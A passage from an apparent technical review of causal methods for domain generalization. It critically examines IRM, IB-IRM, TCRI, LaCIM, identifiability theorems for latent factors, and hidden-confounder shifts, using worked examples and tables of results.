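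The theorem shows that the IRM objective hardly penalizes this predictor, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn one rule for familiar backgrounds and another for unfamiliar ones, with almost no data for the second. The result still rules out any general guarantee based on a low penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that IRM would be safe if the training domains covered the range of possible domains, but ERM should then do about as well.

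### When shape alone determines the label

Ahuja and colleagues found another failure in 2021 that affects linear models no matter how many domains they train on. It occurs when the invariant features are fully informative, for example when annotators look only at the animal.

Let S and Z each be +1 or −1, and let the label equal S. The rule "predict the sign of 2S + Z" is right for every combination of S and Z. It makes no errors in any training domain, however S and Z are correlated, so it satisfies the IRM condition if we count errors. But if Z is +5 or −5 in a new domain, the rule's prediction depends only on Z. A photograph with far more green than any in the training set could have this effect.

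Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of S and Z in the new domain also occurred in training. Both fail if Z can take values outside its training range. If S can also take values outside its training range, no method can guarantee success when there is a gap between the two classes in training. Many boundaries fit in the gap, and the training data don't determine which one is right. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the training data fix the slope of the line.

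Their remedy uses the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep as little information as possible beyond what it needs to predict the label. If Z matches S 90% of the time, S alone carries 1 bit of information, and S and Z together carry about 1.47 bits. Either representation predicts the label perfectly, so the principle favours S alone, which carries less information. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the model's output. Without this penalty, gradient descent can still discard Z in this example, but it takes much longer.

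The bottleneck can't replace the invariance penalty. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two bits differ, and a single spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than those two do. The spurious bit is also simpler, so a bottleneck alone would select it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two penalties in IB-IRM and compare it with IB-ERM, which has only the bottleneck. They prove that, under their assumptions, IB-IRM works for both fully and partially informative features.

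Their synthetic tests support this only in part. The table shows test error in classification.

| Invariant features | Training domains | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

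The bottleneck alone nearly solves the fully informative task, and IRM helps with the partially informative one when there are six domains. IB-IRM should do well on both, but with six domains it loses almost all of its advantage on the fully informative task. The theorem describes the best solution to an idealized problem, while the experimental results also depend on training and on the weights of the two penalties. A developer who doesn't know which kind of features the data contain may not know how to set those weights.

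### Splitting the features into two groups

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) point out in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* that a model can also pass the invariance test by keeping too few causes. Suppose smoking and age both affect a disease, and the age mix among smokers is the same at every training hospital, as is the age mix among non-smokers. A model that uses only smoking then passes the test, but it fails at a hospital with older patients.

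Their method learns two representations, φ for the causes and ψ for everything else. It requires that the two together contain all the information about the label Y, and that φ(X) and ψ(X) are independent given Y within each domain. They assume the graph S → Y → Z, with arrows from E to S and Z. Within a domain, conditioning on Y blocks the path between S and Z, so putting S in φ and Z in ψ satisfies the independence requirement. The requirement also keeps the causes together. Putting smoking in φ and age in ψ would violate it, because the disease is a collider between them. Among patients with the disease, the non-smokers may tend to be older.

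Kaur and colleagues needed a record of Z to enforce a similar independence, but here the model learns its own ψ. The training loss is

α L(φ) + (1 − α) Lₑ(φ, ψ) + λ × IRM penalty + β × dependence between φ and ψ given Y,

averaged over the domains. L(φ) is the loss of the predictor that the developer will keep. Lₑ(φ, ψ) is the loss of a second predictor, which uses both representations and has a separate final layer for each domain, so ψ can learn associations that hold only there. After training, the developer discards ψ and the second predictor.

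To measure dependence, Salaudeen and Koyejo use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples with the same label, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(K_φ H K_ψ H)/n²,

where K_φ and K_ψ are tables of the similarity between every pair of examples under each representation, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if examples that are similar under φ also tend to be similar under ψ.

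The independence condition is symmetric in φ and ψ, so the IRM penalty has to identify which of them contains the causes. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that the penalty fails to do this if the effects of the label also give invariant predictions in the training domains. The independence condition also fails in LaCIM's graph, where the hidden cause U links S and Z within each domain even after we condition on the label.

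In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) extend the method to stable features that the label causes. The argument for keeping these features together is weaker, because if each has its own independent noise, they are all independent given the label, and a model could divide them between φ and ψ in any way. Salaudeen and Koyejo regard ERM as sufficient when S causes Z and is fully informative, and report that their method also works in experiments on that case. According to Ahuja and colleagues' result, however, ERM is sufficient only while the new data stay within the range of the training data.

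Salaudeen and Koyejo report that the 2022 version was competitive with other methods in average accuracy and better in the worst domain, and that the 2024 version was better in both respects, on semi-synthetic and real data. In 2022 they also found that the independence measure was better than standard validation for choosing between trained models. This could be useful because a developer has no labelled data from the new domain to validate on.

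*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to unlabeled data, and Behnam and Wang's SaCRL (2026) uses the training data to choose among three constraints. IRM's scores on Colored MNIST date from 2019 and 2022, so they don't show what current models can do. The results on the number of domains are theorems, so they hold for networks of any size if their assumptions are met.

### What invariances reveal about the graph

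The tests in invariant causal prediction can also reveal part of the graph. In the linear example with b = 1 and b = −1 and a shift in the mean of X₁, the label's distribution given X₁ alone is the same in both domains, but it differs between them when conditioned on no features, on X₂ alone, or on both features.

If there are no hidden common causes and every independence in the data comes from d-separation in the graph (the faithfulness assumption), only one arrangement of arrows around the label fits the tests. The label depends on the domain until we condition on X₁, so the graph must contain E → X₁ → Y. Conditioning on X₂ as well makes the label depend on the domain again, so X₂ must be a collider, E → X₂ ← Y. We can't tell from the tests whether X₁ also affects X₂ directly.

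In *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) prove a general result they call graphical-invariance duality. We can use a known graph to work out which representations have a relationship with the label that carries over to a new domain, but certain invariances in the training data can also identify these representations when we don't know the graph.

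One direction of this correspondence needs no faithfulness assumption, because d-separation from the domain always implies invariance. The other direction can fail when two influences cancel. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes, A and B, where

Y = A + B + N_Y and B = −A + N_B.

A affects the label directly and also through B, and these effects cancel, leaving Y = N_B + N_Y. Setting A to 0 therefore doesn't change the label's distribution. Setting B to 0 gives Y = A + N_Y, which also has the same distribution if A and N_B are identically distributed. The empty set then passes the tests in all three domains, so they don't reveal either cause. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but with limited data a near-cancellation can look the same.

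The training domains must also include the kinds of change that will occur in the new domain. Suppose b had been 1 in both training domains and only the mean of X₁ had shifted. The set {X₁, X₂} would then have passed, and we would have concluded that there is no arrow from E to X₂. A model that used both features would beat the parent predictor in training but do much worse than it in a new domain with b = −1.

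## Can the hidden factors and their graph be identified from observational data?

The invariance tests could orient the arrows around the label because X₁ and X₂ were already measured. With photographs, we have to find both the variables behind the pixels and the arrows between them. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to a stated ambiguity such as an unknown scale. With a single domain and no further assumptions, neither the variables nor the arrows are identifiable in general, even from unlimited data. More domains help identify both, but only if we also assume something about what stays the same across domains.

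### Arrows among known variables

In the linear example with b = 1, X₁ has variance 1, Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, where both noise terms have variance 1. Now reverse both arrows:

X₂ ~ N(0, 3), Y = (2/3)X₂ + N′_Y, X₁ = (1/2)Y + N₁,

with noise variances of 2/3 for Y and 1/2 for X₁. The second model gives the three variables the same variances (1, 2 and 3) and the same covariances as the first. Those numbers fully determine a normal distribution with mean zero, so the two models fit any data set from this domain equally well. But the label's parent is X₁ (the toxin) in the first and X₂ (the symptom) in the second, so a developer who wants to keep the parents would keep different features.

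Graphs with the same d-separations are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have edges between the same pairs of variables and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. The chains X₁ → Y → X₂ and X₁ ← Y ← X₂ are therefore equivalent to each other and to the fork X₁ ← Y → X₂. Independence tests can distinguish these three graphs from the collider X₁ → Y ← X₂, but not from each other.

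Data from a second domain can help distinguish between the graphs. For each graph, the last three columns of the table list the variables whose mechanisms must have changed to explain a given difference between the domains.

| Graph | Label's parent | b moves from 1 to −1 | b moves from 1 to 2 | Mean of X₁ moves from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y → X₂ | X₁ | X₂ | X₂ | X₁ |
| X₂ → Y → X₁ | X₂ | Y | X₂ and Y | X₁, X₂ and Y |
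| X₁ ← Y → X₂ | None | X₂ | X₂ | X₁ and Y |

When b changes from 1 to −1, the variance of X₂ stays at 3. In the reversed chain, only the slope of Y on X₂ changes, from 2/3 to −2/3. Each chain therefore has one changed mechanism, so we can't choose between them by preferring the graph with the fewest changes. If we assume that the label's mechanism is fixed, we can rule out the reversed chain, because the label's mechanism changes there.

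When b moves from 1 to 2, the variance of X₂ rises from 3 to 9, the slope of Y on X₂ falls from 2/3 to 4/9, and the noise variance of Y falls from 2/3 to 2/9. The reversed chain requires two mechanisms to change and the original requires only one, so both assumptions favour the original. Neither assumption rules out the fork until X₁ also shifts, which is why invariant causal prediction returned no features when only b varied.

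These assumptions can be wrong. If X₂ were the parent and the rule for the label had changed sign between the domains, the data would look the same as in the first case, and the fixed-label assumption would lead us to select the wrong chain.

Non-normal noise can reveal the direction of an arrow within a single domain. Suppose X and N are independent fair coins with values −1 and 1, and Y = X + N. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves an error of (X − N)/2. The error is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, and it is −1 or 1 when Y is 0. A linear model with an arrow from Y to X would therefore need noise that depends on Y, which contradicts the assumption of independent noise. LiNGAM, a method from 2006, uses this asymmetry. It recovers the noise terms with independent component analysis (ICA), which separates a linear mixture into independent non-normal sources, and then uses the absence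 of loops in the graph to match each noise term to its variable.

Ordinary ICA fails when a hidden common cause makes the noise terms dependent. FCI, a classical algorithm that allows for hidden causes, returns only a Markov equivalence class. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane, 2026) uses data from several domains instead. Its method, LinADMG, assumes that X = BX + N, where B holds the direct effects between measured variables and stays the same in every domain, while the distribution of the noise N changes. If these changes let an existing method recover the noise terms up to their order and scale, LinADMG can identify every arrow between measured variables. It then marks two variables as confounded if their noise terms are dependent. This test misses hidden causes whose effects cancel. For example, N₁ = U₁ + U₂ and N₂ = U₁ − U₂ are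 independent if U₁ and U₂ are independent normal variables of equal variance.

The number of domains needed depends on how the noise changes. Two are enough if the noise terms are independent normal variables within each domain and their variances change by different factors. If each domain only rescales noise of arbitrary shape, the condition involves all products of four scale factors, so three variables require at least 15 domains. Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated and semi-synthetic data. The method would not apply if b changed, because b is one of the coefficients in B.

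### Why the variables themselves are ambiguous

Suppose that an image is X = g(S, Z), where S and Z are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

S′ = (S + Z)/√2 and Z′ = (S − Z)/√2.

S′ and Z′ are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A second function g′ can produce the same image by computing S and Z from S′ and Z′ and then applying g. The two models give X the same distribution, and a network trained only to generate or compress images could learn either. If S is the animal's shape and Z is the greenness of the ground, S′ is an equal mixture of both. Rotations by other angles also give models with the same distribution of X.

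Non-normal factors would solve this problem if g were linear, but not if g can be any smooth function. We can apply an increasing function to each factor to make it normal, rotate the pair, and transform the results back to the original distributions. A flexible g′ can undo all three steps.

Data from a second domain can rule out the rotation. Suppose S has variance 4 in that domain, while Z keeps variance 1. The covariance of S′ and Z′ is now (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If we assume that the true factors are independent in every domain and that g never changes, we can reject the rotated pair. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated pair would still be independent and we could not reject it. Many theorems in causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent causal variables from raw data, therefore require different factors to change in different ways across domains. A nonlinear g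 allows many more ways to mix the factors than rotation alone, so these theorems usually need more than two domains.

### What labels add

Labels can sometimes remove the need for a second domain. Suppose the image determines S and Z exactly and Y = S + N_Y, where the noise N_Y averages zero for every image. Then E[Y | X] = S, so ordinary regression on enough labelled images recovers S. The assumption that Z is not a parent of Y rules out the rotated model, in which Y would depend on both S′ and Z′.

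The data can't confirm that assumption. If the true equation were Y = S + Z + N_Y, the rotated factors would give Y = √2 S′ + N_Y, and the label would again appear to have one parent.

Labels are not enough in several common situations:

- The label is a category. A yes-or-no label can reveal only the probability of "yes" for each image, which is one number. If S has ten components, the other nine dimensions remain open. If annotators never make mistakes, the label reveals only the class, and the earlier rule, the sign of 2S + Z, may fit as well as the sign of S.
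- S and Z go together perfectly. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, we can't tell which of the two the label follows. Sun and colleagues concede that S is impossible to identify if it and Z are tied by a deterministic function.
- The image leaves some doubt about S, as a blurred photograph does.
- The label causes Z, so regression uses Z as well as S.

### LaCIM's theorem

In LaCIM, a hidden cause U links S and Z, and both the distribution of U and its effects can vary by domain. The theorem by Sun and colleagues covers models that meet these main conditions:

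- The image is f_X(S, Z) plus independent noise, and the label is f_Y(S) plus independent noise.
- Both functions are invertible. Without the noise, the image would determine S and Z, and the label would determine S.
- Given U and the domain, the components of S and Z are independent and have distributions from the exponential family, which includes the normal, gamma and beta distributions. A few statistics describe each component. For a normal variable s they are s and s².
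- U has a finite number of values, R, and the m training domains mix these values in sufficiently different proportions.
- The parameters of S and Z vary enough across the combinations of domain and U.

The last two conditions imply that

m ≥ R and m × R ≥ max(k_S q_S, k_Z q_Z) + 1,

where q is the number of components and k the number of statistics for each component. Suppose that S and Z each have ten normal components whose means and variances change. If U has two values, sunny mornings and snowy evenings, the formula gives at least 11 photographers. If U has five values it gives five, because each combination of photographer and weather works like a separate domain.

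Under these conditions, any model in the family that reproduces P(X, Y) in every training domain has the correct P(Y | S). Its statistics for S equal the true ones, except for their order and added constants. The same holds separately for Z, so no background information can enter the recovered S. The label helps here because S is the part of the latent factors that the image and the label share.

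Requiring f_Y to be invertible is a strong assumption, because a label such as "cow" can't determine ten components of an animal's appearance. For categories, Sun and colleagues prove the weaker result that some identifiable model comes as close as we like to the true distribution of images and labels. The true model may still be unidentifiable. In the rotation example with a linear g, two factors whose variances never change can't be identified, even though they are very close to an identifiable pair whose variances change by slightly different amounts.

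Invertibility of f_X is also hard to guarantee. Sun and colleagues defend it by noting that autoencoders can reconstruct images from a short code. But a code that can reconstruct an image need not include the shape of an animal hidden behind a bush.

### Training and prediction in LaCIM

The theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't supply a training method. To train a model, Sun and colleagues adapt the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder estimates an image's latent factors and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Their version adds a classifier that receives only S.

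All domains share the decoder p(x | s, z) and the classifier p(y | s), which correspond to the two invariant mechanisms. Each domain e has its own encoder q(s, z | x, e) and its own prior p(s, z | e), the distribution of the factors before the model sees an image. The prior absorbs the effect of U, so no part of the network represents U separately. The loss for one labelled image is

−log q(y | x, e) − E_q[ (p(y | s)/q(y | x, e)) × log( p(x | s, z) p(s, z | e)/q(s, z | x, e) ) ],

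where E_q averages over the encoder's proposals and q(y | x, e) is the classifier's average output for them. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second favours proposals that reconstruct the image well and are plausible in that domain, with more weight on those that also explain the label.

Because a new domain has no encoder of its own, LaCIM searches for the pair (s, z) that makes the image most likely under the shared decoder, with an extra term to keep the values at a reasonable scale. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, improves the best one with gradient steps, and passes the resulting s to the classifier.

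This search doesn't use P(S, Z | E), the part that changes between domains. It also discards any uncertainty about S. For the blurred outline in the earlier example, the search selects a dog regardless of who took the photograph, so the classifier can assign "dog" a probability near 100% even for Carla's photograph, where the true probability is 51%.

### LaCIM's experiments

Sun and colleagues first used simulated data, where they knew the true factors. They matched each learned factor to a true one and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. Their preprint gives the mean score over five generated data sets, with the same total number of examples in each row.

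| Training data | Score for S | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|
| All domains pooled | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Three separate domains | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Five separate domains | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Separating the domains improves recovery, as the theorem suggests, but recovery is still far from perfect even on data generated from the right graph. It is worse for S, the factor the classifier needs.

The other experiments measure accuracy in a new domain. NICO contains photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow, and its domains differ in how often each animal appears in each setting. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 95% and 99% of the time in the training domains and 10% in the test domain. The brain scans come from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, and their domains are defined by the patient's age or by a biomarker called tau. The third column shows results for the same autoencoder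 without the split between S and Z.

| Test | ERM | IRM | No split | LaCIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO, 8 training domains | 60.3% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| NICO, 14 training domains | 59.3% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| Coloured digits, 2 domains | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Brain scans by age, 2 domains | 62.1% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Brain scans by tau, 2 domains | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.3% |

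LaCIM has the highest score in every row. The comparison with the unsplit model best isolates the graph's contribution, and there the gain is 0.7 to 3.0 points. On the brain scans, the gain is no larger than the variation between runs. The digit test was also easier than Arjovsky and colleagues' version, because Sun and colleagues left the label noise out of their main experiment. They argued that with the noise, the digit would be correlated with the label but would not cause it.

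The theorem offers little support for the experiments with two domains. Since R can't exceed m, m × R is at most 4, which allows only one normal component in S and one in Z if their means and variances both change. A single number is unlikely to describe all the disease-related regions of a brain. The labels in all these tests are also categories, so only the weaker result applies.

The preprint includes a more direct test of whether the model ignores the background. Sun and colleagues made 120 new images by placing the animal from one photograph into the scene of another. LaCIM classified 55% of them correctly, and the other methods classified 49% to 50% correctly. This is weak evidence, because random guessing with even odds would score at least 55% about one time in six.

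### Latent covariate shift

In *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a setting with labelled data from several domains and unlabelled data from the new domain. They define latent covariate shift as a change in P(S) that leaves P(Y | S) the same. This lets the mix of labels vary between domains, for example when one country has more cows than another.

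Liu and colleagues criticize LaCIM because its proof treats U as part of the domain, which leaves S and Z independent within each domain. LaCIM's published theorem does allow S and Z to be dependent within a domain, but only if U takes finitely many values and S and Z are independent given U. Liu and colleagues instead let S influence Z directly, as in the example of cows on grass. Their graph is Y ← S → Z, and the domain changes the distributions of the noise terms N_S and N_Z.

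The full model is not identifiable. Compare

S := N_S, Z := S + N_Z, X := f(S, Z)

with

S := N_S, Z := N_Z, X := f(S, S + Z).

Both models produce the same images. In the first, the animal influences the background. In the second, it doesn't, and the process that forms the image combines the two. But S equals N_S in both, so a method can recover S without determining whether there is an arrow from S to Z.

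The proof first uses a theorem from nonlinear ICA to recover the noise terms up to order and scale. For n normal noise terms whose means and variances change across domains, the usual version of this theorem requires 2n + 1 domains. The proof then uses the labels to identify which terms belong to S, because within a domain the label depends on N_S but not on N_Z. This identifies S up to scale, and the final layer of the classifier can compensate for the unknown scale.

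In a simulation with one-dimensional S and Z and five domains, the learned factor had a correlation of 0.96 with the true N_S. But the simulated label was S³ with no noise. Since the images determined S, ordinary regression could have recovered S³ from one labelled domain, so the simulation is not a demanding test of the theory.

To test on real images, Liu and colleagues resampled PACS to create three levels of difference in label frequencies between domains, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table shows average accuracy on the held-out domain. The method M3SDA makes the distribution of features match across domains.

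| Method | Divergence 0.3 | Divergence 0.5 | Divergence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.6% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| M3SDA | 86.6% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| LaCIM | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 87.4% | 87.3% | 86.0% |

M3SDA loses its advantage as the label frequencies diverge across domains, as expected when the distribution of S varies with the domain. LaCIM scores 11 to 13 points below ERM. Liu and colleagues ran LaCIM as a baseline for their own method, so another implementation might do better. Three training domains are also few for LaCIM's theorem. Still, the gains in LaCIM's original experiments did not carry over to this data set.

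Their own method beats ERM by 1.3 to 3.8 points, but it includes a term that pushes the model towards confident predictions on the unlabelled images. They report that this term alone adds about ten points on PACS. Without it, the method would probably score below ERM, so the gain is weak evidence that identifying S improved accuracy.

### Stable blocks of factors

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) derives 30 earlier identifiability results from one theorem. The theorem applies to data sets that share some invariance. For example, two photographs may show the same object from different angles, or a group of factors may have the same distribution at two hospitals. Under the theorem, an encoder recovers the group of factors involved in the invariance if its output satisfies the invariance and keeps all the information in the group.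 The group is then block-identifiable, meaning the output contains everything about these factors and nothing about the others, but may mix the group's factors with one another in any invertible way.

Each invariance needs at least two data sets, and often more. The researcher must know which data sets share the invariance and, in the general theorem, how many factors it covers. A further, demanding condition is that the invariance must break for any function that depends on a factor it doesn't cover. Suppose that the greenness of the background is normally distributed with variance 1, and that its mean is 0 in one country and 1 in another. Its squared distance from 1/2 has the same distribution in both countries, so the condition fails. A third country with a mean of 3 would rule out this particular function.

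Two studies of domain adaptation prove related results for invariant factors, whose distribution doesn't change across domains. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that the learned invariant factors don't depend on the true varying ones if the domains differ enough. *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses the differences between domains to set up linear equations whose only solution separates the invariant factors from the varying ones.

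A stable group isn't always the set of the label's parents. In LaCIM, the distribution of S changes between domains, so the suitable constraint on S is that P(Y | S) stays the same. Yao and colleagues cover this case by requiring the same prediction error in every domain, as VREx does.

They also show that the invariance needn't come from a causal intervention, so finding the variables requires weaker causal assumptions than finding the arrows between them. In a simulation with the chain A → B → C, they gave B a new distribution and cut its links to both neighbours, while C kept following the old values of B. No real intervention on B could do this. The learned block still predicted A and C well (R² of 0.86 and 0.87) and barely predicted B (0.07).

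Factors outside every invariant group are generally not identifiable, but they may be if they are independent of the invariant group and the encoder keeps all the information in the input.

Yao and colleagues also applied VREx to real videos of ants to detect grooming and estimate how a chemical affected it. In one sampling scheme, a moderate penalty reduced the relative bias of the estimated effect from 100% under ERM to 20%. A much heavier penalty made the results worse. Because nobody knows the true latent factors, the experiment tests whether the penalty is useful, not whether the model recovered those factors.

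### Recovering the whole latent graph

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover every latent factor and every arrow between them. Earlier theorems this strong generally assumed a simple mixing function, such as a linear one, or experiments that change one factor at a time, where researchers know which experiments changed the same factor. Ng and colleagues allow any smooth invertible mixing function and let several unknown mechanisms change at once.

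They assume instead that each factor is a function of its parents plus normal noise. Consider A → B with B = f(A) + noise of variance σ², where A is normal with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the joint density is

−A²/2 − (B − f(A))²/(2σ²).

Its second derivative with respect to B is −1/σ², which is the same everywhere. Its second derivative with respect to A is

−1 − f′(A)²/σ² + (B − f(A)) f″(A)/σ²,

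which varies if f is curved. Third derivatives measure this variation, so they can show that B is the factor without children. The algorithm finds such a factor, records its parents, sets it aside and repeats the search among the rest. If f is a straight line, both second derivatives are constant and the direction stays hidden, as it did for the normal chains of X₁, Y and X₂.

The number of domains is at least

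3n + 3 × (connected pairs) + (triangles) − 2 × (factors without children) + 1,

where n is the number of factors. Pairs and triangles are counted after connecting any two parents of the same child. This gives 8 domains for S → Z, 14 for a chain of three factors and 56 for a chain of ten. An earlier method that uses only second derivatives needs 9 domains for the chain of three, but it can't recover all the directions.

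Each recovered factor may still be a function of both the true factor and its "surrounding parents", the parents that also have arrows to all of its children. In the graph S → Z, S has no parents, so the method recovers it up to a transformation of S alone, but the recovered background, Z, may contain some of S. If the arrow ran from Z to S, the recovered S could contain background, and a classifier built on it could still fail in a new domain.

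The theory does not allow for a hidden cause such as LaCIM's U unless the image also determines that cause. Ng and colleagues tested the method only on simulations with three factors, where it recovered the right graph for both structures they tried.

The table compares the results. In the fourth row, the mixing function turns the factors into the image without adding noise.

| Result | Main assumptions | Number of domains | What it recovers | Remaining ambiguity |
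|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCIM | Invertible functions plus noise for image and label; S and Z independent given U and the domain | m ≥ R and m × R ≥ max(k_S q_S, k_Z q_Z) + 1 | S, Z and the distribution of Y given S | Order and constants, separately for S and Z |
| Latent covariate shift | S may cause Z; independent noise terms; invertible mixing | 2n + 1 for n normal noise terms | S | Scale |
| Invariance principle | Known sharing of invariances; all other factors break them | At least 2 data sets per invariance | Each invariant block | Any invertible mixing within a block |
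| General environments | Normal additive noise; effects not all linear; invertible mixing; faithfulness | 8 for S → Z; 14 for a chain of three | All factors and arrows | Order; mixing with surrounding parents |
| LinADMG | Measured variables; fixed linear effects; identifiable noise | 2 or more, depending on how the noise changes | All arrows, and confounding if nothing cancels | None for the arrows |

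### Which assumptions can we test?

Assumptions are easiest to test when the variables are measured. A researcher can then check whether a relationship is linear, whether the noise looks normal, and whether P(Y | S) is the same across the training domains, but not whether P(Y | S) will be the same in a new domain.

For latent factors, a researcher can test the assumptions together. If no model with a shared decoder and classifier fits all the training domains, at least one assumption is wrong. The researcher can run a stricter test by holding out a domain, keeping the decoder and classifier fixed, refitting only the distribution of S and Z, and checking whether the model fits the held-out data. A good fit is weaker evidence than a poor one, because the rotated factors fit as well as the true ones.

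The data usually can't confirm that the image determines every factor, because if two values of S produce the same image, the image can't show which one produced it. The required number and variety of domains depend on the number of factors, which the developer usually has to choose. Checking the estimated parameters helps only if the rest of the model is right.

Researchers can measure agreement with the true factors only if they know them, so the evidence that these methods recover latent variables comes mainly from simulations. Liu et al. simulated two factors, while Yao et al. and Ng et al. simulated three. On real images, researchers usually measure accuracy in a new domain, which can improve for reasons unrelated to identification, as it did with the term that encourages confident predictions. A more direct test of whether the classifier ignores Z is to edit the background and leave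 the animal unchanged, but detecting a modest difference this way requires far more than 120 images.

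## What if a hidden confounder changes from one domain to the next?

LaCIM's hidden cause U affects the label only through S. Suppose instead that U affects the label directly as well as the input. A state's economic policy, for example, may influence both what households earn and whether they receive food stamps. The arrows are

E → U → X → Y and U → Y.

Conditioning on X blocks the path through X but leaves E → U → Y open. Only conditioning on U can block that path, and U is unobserved. This is the case described earlier in which only P(X, Y | U) is stable.

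### A confounder that reverses the slope

Let U be constant within each domain, with

X = −U + N_X and Y = X + 2U + N_Y,

where both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The training domains have U = 2 and U = −2. In the first, X averages −2 and Y = X + 4 + N_Y. In the second, X averages 2 and Y = X − 4 + N_Y. The slope of Y on X is +1 in each domain. In the pooled data, X has variance 5 and its covariance with Y is −3, so the slope is −0.6. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

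The pooled regression predicts −0.6X. Using only the causal slope gives the prediction X. A better predictor also uses m, the average of X in each domain, which equals −U. Then Y = X − 2m + N_Y, and regressing Y on X and m recovers both coefficients from the training data. In a new domain, we can estimate m from unlabelled inputs. The table shows mean squared errors.

| U in the domain | Pooled regression | Causal slope alone | X and the domain's mean of X |
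|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or −2 (training) | 4.20 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.12 | 65 | 1 |

The causal slope alone beats the pooled regression only if U lies between about −0.82 and 0.82. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem for the label's parents, because that theorem requires the features to include all the parents, and here U is missing. The slope of +1 is invariant, but prediction also needs the intercept, which changes with U.

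Methods that compare training domains don't detect the problem. The pooled predictor has a loss of 4.2 in both domains, so the VREx penalty is zero. Rescaling the predictor wouldn't reduce the loss in either domain, so the practical IRM penalty is zero too. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues also got the wrong slope from IRM, VREx and group DRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst training domain.

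A more flexible model can lower the training error to about 2.1. A negative X almost always means U = 2, so the model can learn to add 4 to negative inputs and subtract 4 from positive ones. When U = 4, it still adds 4 where it should add 8, and its error is about 17, which is higher than the straight line's.

### What the predictions know about the label

Reddy and colleagues analyse this kind of shift with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Writing φ for the features φ(X) and Ŷ for the prediction, they show that

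I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)].

The first term is the information the features give about the label within a domain. The second is the part of the features' information that the final layer does not use. The brackets contain the four kinds of shift: in the label, in the label given the features, in the features, and in the features given the label. Different training methods act on different terms. For example, DANN reduces I(φ; E), which can lower the total.

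They then claim that if U affects both X and Y, and an arrow links X and Y in only one direction, the bracketed terms drop out, leaving the within-domain information minus the unused part. They conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each domain, and that invariant features are not enough on their own.

The proof of this claim has a gap. For X → Y, it uses the claims that the first bracket can't be negative and the second can't be positive. But the two brackets are always equal, because each is I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | E). Both claims can hold only if both brackets are zero, which the graph doesn't guarantee. In the example above, with φ(X) = X and equal amounts of data from the two training domains, X carries about 0.91 bits of information about the domain, and 0.28 bits once the label is known. Each bracket is the difference, about 0.63 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits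 that X gives about Y within a domain.

The practical conclusion can still be right, and the example supports it, since the predictor that adjusts to the domain has by far the lowest error. But domain-specific relationships help in a new domain only if something there indicates which relationship applies, as the mean of X does in the example.

A recorded variable that U influences, called a proxy for U, can also help. Let W = U + N_W, where the noise N_W again has variance 1. A pooled regression on X and W predicts X/9 + 8W/9, and its error at U = 4 is 3.37, compared with 6.12 without W. W has no effect on the label, but it helps because it carries information about U, a cause of the label that is missing from the data. Reddy and colleagues argue that such variables generally reduce the shift in the label given the features, provided they are neither ancestors nor descendants of the label.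 Excluding descendants matters because adding an effect of the label, such as chest pain in the earlier hospital example, can make a predictor less stable.

### Signs of hidden confounding in tabular data

Reddy and colleagues looked for confounding in eight data sets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular prediction tasks on topics such as food stamps, hospital readmission and diabetes. They estimated all four kinds of shift and found each one significantly different from zero on every data set. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding.

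This evidence has two problems. First, the estimate of I(Y; E | X) is between 1.88 and 2.13 on seven of the eight data sets, but a yes-or-no label, such as whether a household receives food stamps, can't share more than 1 bit of information with anything. The two brackets should also be equal, but for food stamps one is −2.09 and the other is −0.02. Second, a hidden confounder isn't the only explanation for four simultaneous shifts. If states have different eligibility rules and different populations, E has arrows into both Y and X, and all four distributions can change without a confounder.

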